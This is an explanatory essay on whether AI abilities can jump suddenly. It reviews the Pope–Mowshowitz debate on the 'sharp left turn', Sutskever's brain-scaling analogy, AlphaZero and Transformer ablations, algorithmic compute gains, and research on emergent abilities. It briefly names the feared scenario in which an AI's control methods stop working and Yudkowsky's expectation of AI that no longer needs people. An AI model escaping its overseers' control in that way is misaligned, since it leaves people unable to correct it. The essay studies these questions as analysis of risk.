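Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans became more capable than other animals for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a feared scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many fields and the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable stop working.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but Pope argues that what they learn disappears when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. He makes a rough calculation. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments while natural selection makes one. If culture then preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, the speed of cultural change relative to genetic change is about

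1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

On this account, individual brains could have improved smoothly all along, but what they learned had little lasting effect until culture preserved it. Pope attributes the breadth of human abilities to generations of people who widened the range of things there were to learn, rather than to "some small architectural modification" to the brain.

Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, not millions of small ones whose results they throw away. He doubts that all of OpenAI's preparatory experiments for GPT-4 combined used as much compute as the final run. One method that puts a learning process inside another used 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner process as in the outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of that inner compute. Pope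 therefore sees no billionfold reserve of learning that a small change could suddenly release.

Pope's argument doesn't rule out a small inherited change with vast effects, since such a change might have made people better at learning from one another. But that change in humans would give us no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if humans had developed civilisation slowly and steadily over millions of years, we would surely expect AI to progress more gradually. He concluded that the sudden human gain must be some evidence for sudden gains in AI.

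In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope replied that an observation supports a theory only if the theory made it more likely than it would otherwise have been. A general tendency towards sudden gains would have made the human gain nearly certain, but Pope thinks that culture made it nearly certain anyway. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that there is such a tendency should become 91 per cent confident if they think the human gain had only a 10 per cent chance without it, but only 51 per cent confident if they think the gain had a 95 per cent chance without it. Mowshowitz is right that the human case could be evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well culture alone explains the gain.

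Pope's explanation may be incomplete. Animals do pass on some of what they learn, as the local traditions of chimpanzees show. If they already had a way to do this but made little use of it, something else must have made it more worthwhile for our ancestors. Besides storing knowledge, culture gives people a second way to search for useful ideas, alongside natural selection, because they vary their practices and copy the ones that work. We don't know exactly what started that search, so it is hard to rule out something similar in AI.

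AI may also have a bottleneck. In 2023, a user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the model would not retain it for the next conversation. This is a little like how an animal's knowledge is lost when the animal dies. A good way to keep and combine what many copies of a model learn might therefore have broad effects.

Pope accepts that progress could become very fast if AIs contributed to AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks this is much like people learning how to teach other people, and sees no reason for the gains to be less general. Pope considers AI research only slightly similar to human culture, and data gathering moderately similar. He points out that a system can improve itself only where it can distinguish better answers from worse ones. That is easy in chess and mathematical proof but much harder in military strategy or engineering design, so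 self-improvement might be quite uneven.

Ngo had made a point similar to Pope's in a published 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that if human history contained one strange threshold, we should expect AI to have some strange thresholds of its own. For instance, developers may be able to simply run more of an AI, whereas people can't combine their brains into a larger one. Ngo objected that it was difficult to make a trained network use more computing power. That objection is weaker now because OpenAI's o1 and later models can use more computing time on a question.

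Ngo also argued that people will make AI's progress smoother by doing whatever it can't yet do. Culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky largely agreed about early AI, which he expected to add one skill at a time to what people already do. But he thought this would last only until an AI was powerful enough to no longer need people.

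### One lineage, many differences

Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, hands, childhood, diet and much else. To find out which differences mattered, we would want to compare species that have some of them but not others. Even five differences, each present or absent, can occur in 32 combinations, and chimpanzees and humans provide only two. Our closer relatives are extinct, so we can't test their abilities.

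Some unusual human traits may have resulted from culture rather than caused it. Adult milk digestion, for instance, spread after people began keeping animals, so it can't explain why they started. Children's readiness to learn from adults may similarly have evolved further once there was more to learn.

Ngo suggests looking at two other evolutionary leaps, the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared in the fossil record more than 500 million years ago. These might help show how often evolution produces sudden changes, but not what made human abilities so broad.

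One case is still enough to show that something is possible, and evolution did get from an ape to a human in a few million years without foresight. But the implications for AI depend on how it happened. If the cause was a larger brain, developers might only need more compute. If it was a better way of thinking, they might need a new algorithm. If it was a better ability to copy one another, they might need a way for models to share what they learn.

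### Sutskever's steeper line

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used human evolution to make a different point at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024, suggesting that AI researchers may have found only the first of several scaling rules. According to Clark (2024), his main message was that pre-training would end because the supply of data is limited. He then showed a graph of mammals' body and brain mass, which *An observation on self play* describes as having a straight line for most of the animals and a steeper one for hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. In the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead*, Sutskever comments that "there is a precedent".

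Graphs like this use logarithmic scales, on which a straight line means

brain mass = a × (body mass)ᵇ

where a sets the height of the line and b its slope. If b is 0.75, an animal with ten times the body mass has 5.6 times the brain mass. If b is 1.5, it has 32 times the brain mass. Raising a gives every animal a larger brain by the same factor, whereas raising b makes more difference to larger animals. The closest equivalent to b in AI is the scaling exponent, which says how fast a model's error falls as training compute grows. An algorithm with a better exponent would gain a larger advantage with every increase in compute.

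But the steeper line could come from many small increases in a (the line's height) rather than one increase in b (its slope), so it doesn't show that hominids followed a single new rule. Suppose that an early hominid weighed 40 kilograms and had a 450-gram brain, while a much later one weighed 60 kilograms and had a 1,350-gram brain. The body would be 1.5 times as heavy and the brain three times as heavy, giving a slope of about 2.7 on logarithmic axes. Yet the hominids living at any one time might have followed the ordinary mammal slope, while the whole line rose as brains grew over many generations.

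Brain mass also isn't a measure of ability, and body mass isn't comparable to training compute. If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger, as Herculano-Houzel thinks, its size doesn't require a new rule for building brains. The line may be steeper only because hominids found enough food to support larger brains.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticizes another biological argument in the talk, that a ten-layer artificial network should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, because it treats artificial and biological neurons as equivalent. The argument about the slope does not depend on that assumption. It shows that a relationship found across many species can change in one lineage, so AI researchers have some reason not to assume that their present scaling rule is the only one possible. But they can't infer from it how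 likely they are to find a better rule, or how many abilities that rule would improve.

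## What new architectures did: AlphaZero and the Transformer

AI researchers, unlike students of human evolution, can test a single change directly by ablation, which means removing it and measuring the effect. Two designs from 2017 help show how much a new architecture can do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, and DeepMind soon extended it to other board games as AlphaZero. Google's Transformer began as a translation system and later became the architecture of GPT-3.

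### A simpler Go program

DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs had two neural networks. A policy network, which first learned by imitating human experts, suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead, and it also played some simulated games to the end with quick, rough moves to see who won. The version now called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

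AlphaGo Zero dropped much of this. It used one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, skipped the quick games, and learned entirely by playing itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its training repeated four steps.

1. The network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win.
2. The search looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network suggested.
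3. The program uses the search to play whole games against itself.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

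In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited the algorithmic change with making the program much more powerful and efficient. But DeepMind had made several changes, and it trained four networks to measure two of them. Switching to a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about another 600. Neither gain came from self-play as such, because all four networks learned from the same set of games.

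Discarding human knowledge seems to have mattered less than the new algorithm and architecture. AlphaGo Master used both but kept human games and hand-designed features. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185, so Master achieved about three quarters of the rise while still using human knowledge. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument a little, since he emphasised that the program improved after DeepMind threw away centuries of Go expertise. But self-play did beat pure imitation. DeepMind also trained the same network only to predict human moves. That version predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

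Even within Go, AlphaGo Zero learned different skills at different times. It discovered many standard corner sequences on its own but was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

### One algorithm for three games

Two months after announcing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how DeepMind removed the parts that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected positions to get more training data from each game, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move in one direction. It had also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, whereas AlphaZero allows for draws. DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that it scaled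 the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

| Game | Training time needed to overtake a leading program | Result of 100 games after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after its three days of training |

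The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This was not obvious beforehand. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post that October, Mowshowitz expected the method to work in chess with almost no changes. Another reader doubted it, arguing that counting the pieces in chess is a good guide to who is ahead and that exact calculation often decides the game, so a fast search with a crude evaluation should beat a slow search with a clever one. That reader suspected that the best chess program might use no neural network at all.

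AlphaZero's results seemed to refute this, since it examined only 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. But the sceptical reader roughly calculated that AlphaZero's chips could do perhaps 5,000 times as many operations a second as Stockfish's processors. The reader guessed that a Stockfish sped up by that much would have scored about 80 per cent against ordinary Stockfish, whereas AlphaZero scored 64 per cent against it (counting a draw as half a win). The comparison is crude because the two kinds of chip do different kinds of operation, but it suggests that the chess result is better evidence of the algorithm's breadth than of its superiority.

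The breadth was also limited to games with exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result, which a program can easily practise by playing itself. AlphaZero did not give computers a new ability in chess, since Deep Blue had beaten the human world champion in 1997, nineteen years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. That gap shrinks to hours if we date each ability by when AlphaZero gained it rather than by when any program first had it. The timing was so close because DeepMind chose to run the three training jobs at about the same time.

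### How Yudkowsky and Hanson read the result

Yudkowsky was struck by how fast Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that, in his words, DeepMind was "not really bothering any more". In his debate with Hanson, he had argued mainly from AI systems that improve themselves, but here a better and simpler architecture was enough to produce rapid progress. He admitted losing money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

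Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more general tool, and that computer science already had many. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted straight lines to data far better than people can, and these methods work in many fields, but they have brought nobody close to AGI. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of a machine with broad abilities. Finding one more tool would therefore be little evidence on whether adding a last one will ever be enough for AGI. He thought the best evidence would be whether strong, broad systems turn out to be simple or complicated.

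Hanson had the stronger argument about breadth, because AlphaGo Zero played one game and AlphaZero only three. But his test can now be tried on language models, which are broader systems with a fairly simple basic design.

### Reading in order and looking back

Before 2017, the leading language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory:

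new memory = f(old memory, next word)

The best-known kind of recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). It has adjustable gates that control what the network keeps, adds and passes on. The gates help it remember for longer, but information from the first word of a 500-word passage still has to survive 499 updates to reach the end. Training is also slow. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a computer must calculate the memory after the ninth word before it can calculate the memory after the tenth, so it can't share the work among many processors.

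Attention lets a network look directly at other words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer around it. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query (what this word is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

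attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose a network is processing "are" in "the letters in the drawer are old", and only three words matter. If "letters" scores 2, "drawer" 1 and "the" 0, the weights are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The network therefore takes most of its information from "letters", the word that "are" has to agree with. Training determines the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to program a rule about plurals.

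Any two words are now one step apart, and the computer can process every word in a training text at once, but the network has to compare every pair of words. For n words, the main calculation takes about n² × d operations with attention and about n × d² with a recurrent layer, where d is now the length of the list that represents each word. If d is 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but ten times as much for a 5,120-word document.

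Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks to help with long sentences, and Vaswani and colleagues showed that it worked better without the recurrence. The Transformer was therefore partly a simplification, like AlphaGo Zero, but it also combined several components. Without recurrence, the network had no information about word order, so its designers added a signal marking each word's position. They also ran several sets of attention side by side and used residual connections like those in AlphaGo Zero.

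### Translation first, breadth later

In 2017 the Transformer's main achievement was better translation. On BLEU, a 100-point scale for how closely a translation matches human ones, the smaller of two Transformers scored 27.3 from English to German. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.4 with about 23 times as much training compute. From English to French, the same small Transformer did worse than every earlier system in the comparison, and only the larger one beat them all. Vaswani and colleagues reported results on only one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and each task needed its own training.

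Pre-training brought much broader gains, and it also worked with the older architecture. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) reports that pre-training an LSTM translation system raised its English-to-German scores from 21.3 to 24.0 on one test and from 24.3 to 27.0 on another. The gain depended on a large amount of extra text. When the researchers pre-trained the system only on the sentences in its translation data, it did about as badly as it did without pre-training.

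In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI pre-trained a Transformer, now called GPT-1, and then adjusted it separately for tasks such as answering questions and classifying documents. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* reports that removing pre-training lowered the average score by 14.8 points, while replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6. At this size, pre-training contributed more than the architecture to performance across many tasks.

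*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared Transformers of the same design with and without pre-training. Pre-training significantly improved performance on almost every benchmark. The exception was English-to-French translation, where there was already so much training data that pre-training made little difference.

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (adjustable weights), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from instructions or examples in its prompt, without separate training for each. Kokotajlo noted that specialised systems still beat it on many individual tasks, but he expected it to be far ahead of all other systems on average if none could train for the tests. This general system came three years after the Transformer, and by then developers had also changed how they trained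 the models and made them about 1,500 times larger.

### How much compute did the Transformer save?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the Transformer and other inventions contributed to that progress. They used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new algorithm cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute for a given result and a new one needs 5, the gain is 20. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023, but had not shown which inventions produced it.

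Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text.

| Newer component | Compared with | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
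| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position signals | The original position signals | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU, an older function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of weight adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

The combined gain from these changes can be smaller than the product of their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of a modern Transformer together, the efficiency loss predicted from the individual results was 3.55×, but their fitted curves showed a loss of only 1.33×, and comparing single training runs gave 2.7×. They suggest that an old component may do worse in a modern system than among the parts it was designed for, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. This is a general weakness of ablations, which can make each of several components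 look more important than it was.

They then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve, and α is the scaling exponent. The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the version with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. So the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed how fast models improved with compute much more than the later refinements did.

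The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on the loss or compute level at which we measure it. With the 1.9 already subtracted, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77× at the compute levels of 2017.

The gap widens because, under the formula, halving the part of the loss above 1.9 requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α), which is about 1,700 for the Transformer and 31,000 for the LSTM. Each halving therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 18 times larger. This may be an example of Ngo's guess that more computing power now increases the value of new ideas, since the same architecture would look like a modest improvement on a small computer and a revolutionary one on a very large computer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could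 even do worse than its rivals at small scale and overtake them at larger scale, so researchers might discard it too early.

### Where the 3,360 comes from

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute used by a notable 2023 model. They calculated a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM and divided this gain into three factors.

- **352×** from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.
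- **3.7×** from a better division of compute between model size and data. An influential rule from 2020 implied that a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more data. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow about tenfold.
- **2.6×** from all the smaller improvements they counted, including an estimate of 2× from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

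Since the factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

The Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. This is the best quantitative support in AI for the idea that one algorithmic change can outweigh many small ones. But the 352× gain also required an enormous increase in compute. In the small experiments, the Transformer and all later refinements together produced a gain of only 7.9×. AI Impacts objected to the idea of sudden gains from hardware but made an exception for algorithms that make hardware more useful. By these figures, the Transformer was one. Because developers increased compute over several years, the Transformer's benefit could grow steadily rather than arrive all at once.

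The figures also show that the choice of baseline can make algorithms seem to improve steadily when they haven't changed. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute every year. Their algorithms appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

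The 352× figure is a rough estimate. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁷ operations, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the curves about a hundred-thousandfold. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, while holding the curves to their values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the total in every case. But the 3.7× figure depends on the assumption that developers had been following the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

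The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the test texts were only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) long, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant words. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the exponent. Several found little difference, but Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improved faster than LSTMs at modelling speech.

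The main limitation of loss as a measure of breadth is that it averages over all kinds of text. An algorithm that greatly improved predictions of recipes and sports reports could lower the loss as much as one that slightly improved predictions of everything. Gundlach and colleagues did not test separate abilities, so we can learn a lot from their results about the size of the gain but very little about how widely it spread.

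### Could another architecture have done the same?

The Transformer lets many processors work on a text at once. This is one of its greatest practical advantages, and counting operations leaves it out. An LSTM might need a manageable amount of arithmetic but still take far too long to train. Researchers have since found ways around this. State-space models such as Mamba keep a running memory, like LSTMs, but update it only by multiplying and adding. A computer can therefore merge many updates into one, just as discounts of 10 and then 20 per cent combine into a single discount of 28 per cent.

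*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for LSTMs and for the GRU, a simpler recurrent design. The method starts with a guess for the memory after every word, checks how far each guess is from what the previous one implies, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough. This made the calculation up to 665 times faster than going word by word, which let the team, at Apple, train recurrent models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared these models with a Transformer and Mamba2 of similar size, all trained on the same collection of text, with the amount of data scaled to model size by the Chinchilla rule.

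| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Science questions (ARC-C) | Finishing a passage (HellaSwag) | Pronouns (WinoGrande) | Everyday physics (PIQA) | Academic subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 40.0% | 69.8% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 26.6% |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 25.3% |
| Adapted GRU | 9.19 | 39.7% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 34.3% | 63.0% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 23.1% |

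Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. All three alternatives had lower perplexity than the Transformer, and Mamba2 also beat the Transformer on every task. The LSTM did better than the Transformer on some tasks and worse on others. We can learn little from the MMLU scores, because guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

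Training these models took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, only about half the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues expected an LSTM to be hundreds of times less efficient than a Transformer. Contrary to their extrapolation, the Transformer also lost its advantage as the models grew. It was ahead of the LSTM at 400 million parameters, with a perplexity of 17.0 against 18.4, but behind at 7 billion.

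The two studies may have reached different results because they used very different LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer of a traditional design. Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM's internal connections and put it in place of attention inside a modern Transformer, keeping the surrounding layers and adding some parts from Mamba. If that explains the difference, much of the 352× comes from the design around attention rather than from attention itself. The Transformer in the Apple study may also have been weaker than necessary, since the team aimed to show that recurrent networks could compete. The Apple comparison can't settle the question alone, but it makes it less likely that attention was the only route to a broadly capable language model.

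Combining architectures can also work. *Language Models with Transformers* (2019) found that adding well-placed LSTM layers to a pre-trained Transformer significantly improved its predictions. Neither kind of layer was effective on its own in those experiments.

Architectures with similar average scores on ordinary text can still differ greatly on particular skills. Danieli and colleagues also trained networks with only one attention or recurrent layer on small artificial tasks. In one, the network had to classify whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The LSTM and GRU scored 100 per cent, while the Transformer scored 53 per cent and Mamba2 51 per cent, close to chance. A recurrent network only has to store "odd" or "even" and switch whenever it reads a one, which is difficult to do with a single weighted average. In a task that required looking up stored items, all four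 scored 100 per cent. A change of architecture can therefore make one ability much easier to learn without affecting another.

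## Whether abilities appear together as models grow and train

AI developers often train the same kind of Transformer at several sizes, from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions. The algorithm hardly changes, so if the larger models can do something that the smaller ones can't, the cause is probably extra size or training. Such a series is therefore a good test of the scale-threshold account. It can also show whether new abilities appear at the same size or at different sizes.

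### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to some size and clearly better beyond it. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these gains, even though the loss on ordinary text fell smoothly as models grew. The tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Developers had not explicitly included these tasks in pre-training, so the gains are fairly good evidence that larger models acquire a broad range of abilities.

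The table gives some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher is DeepMind's. The last column compares each model with the next smaller one in its family.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) | Compute relative to the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3× |
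| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5× |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 2× |
| Maths word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5× |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14× |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14× |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 40× |
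| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9× |

Most of the abilities in the full list arrived fairly close together. Of the 22 figures, 15 lie between 1.3 and 5.0 × 10²³, a factor of about four, and 20 lie within a factor of 40. The largest figure is about 28,000 times the smallest, but most of that range comes from two outliers, the first and last rows of the table.

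That cluster would be impressive if the developers had tested many intermediate model sizes, but they tested very few. GPT-3's largest model used 14 times as much compute as its second largest, with no model in between. Two abilities whose compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten could therefore both first appear in the largest model. Many of the 15 figures are also not independent. Three are for MMLU in different model families, and another six involve chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chain of thought does seem to have helped with several kinds of problem from about the same scale, but that is one broad gain, not six independent ones.

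Some of the spread in when abilities appear is real, because it occurs within a single model family. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers after 2.3 × 10²² training operations, but even its largest model did no better than guessing on Word in Context when given a single example. GPT-3's developers thought the architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later did better than guessing with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, so more scale turned out to be enough without a new algorithm.

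Wei and colleagues also sorted the 210 tests in BIG-Bench, a collaborative benchmark. By their classification, 25 abilities first appeared with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models and 42 with PaLM. On 58 tests, scores rose smoothly with size, and on 45 no model beat guessing. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions. Similar tests often fell into different groups. Scores on a Swedish and German proverb test rose smoothly, while success on a Swahili and English version first appeared with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and on an English version with PaLM. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent.

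The 45 tests that no model could do included Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move and a Python programming challenge. People now routinely use language models to write and run code, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Flat scores in 2022 therefore did not show that models would never gain an ability.

These thresholds depended on more than scale. PaLM's middle-sized model did better than guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tests that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models failed, although it had used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that it may have had better data, with more languages and more computer code, or a better architecture, which split numbers into single digits. The model gained many abilities without extra scale, but it differed from the older models in several ways, and nobody tested those differences separately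 because doing so would have been too expensive.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. When a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, scores follow the pⁿ model, with each token as a step, so scores on long answers stay near zero and then climb steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, n × (1 − p), falls in a straight line as p rises, so the same outputs can show a sudden or a steady gain depending on the measure.

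*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we treat each answer as three digits, we can take the cube root of the score to estimate how often the model got each digit right.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Estimated chance of getting each digit right |
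|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The three models are also unevenly spaced in size. The first step, from 6 to 13 billion parameters, is about one doubling, and the second, from 13 to 175 billion, is nearly four. Scores for whole answers rose by about 6 points per doubling in the first step and 19 in the second, which looks like a breakthrough. The estimated accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so by that measure progress slowed slightly.

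Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models got some answers entirely right, but too rarely for a small test to detect. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks, which had shown none before, by giving credit only when the error fell below a chosen cutoff.

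They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring methods. These were exact matching and multiple choice, which gives a model credit only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The figure doesn't account for how many BIG-Bench tasks used these methods in the first place, which makes it weaker evidence. In a more direct test, they took tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump and scored the same models differently, and the jumps disappeared.

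Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, but did not rule out that language models can have real ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already found jumps on three BIG-Bench tasks even when using scores that give partial credit. They also point out that gradual progress on each step doesn't explain why models should begin to improve on those steps at a particular size.

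### Smooth scores can mislead too

LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which squares the difference between each probability a model gives and the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), then adds up the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on a four-option test, and always gives option A 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it then learns to give every option 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75, although it still cannot tell which answers are right.

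Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found this kind of improvement on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Their models' Brier scores improved while accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, but did not fall below 0.75 until accuracy began to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct option started rising at the same point.

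Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in LaMDA. As the models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, which lowered the loss on both right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Smooth improvement on a multiple-choice test may therefore come partly from a model becoming less overconfident, which is useful but doesn't show that it knows more about the subject. This objection does not apply to the arithmetic results, where the models were getting more digits right.

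### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues suggested looking for thresholds in pre-training loss instead of model size. A small model that trains for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model that trains briefly. To see whether such models have the same abilities, they trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

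Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually rose. These four were MMLU, C-Eval, a set of maths word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

This is some of the best evidence that different abilities can begin to improve at the same point in training. But C-Eval closely resembles MMLU, and the two maths sets contain the same problems, so the result is closer to two abilities starting to improve together, answering exam questions and solving maths problems, than to four. Du and colleagues also checked alternative scores only for the exams, so the way GSM8K is scored could still explain the apparent threshold in maths.

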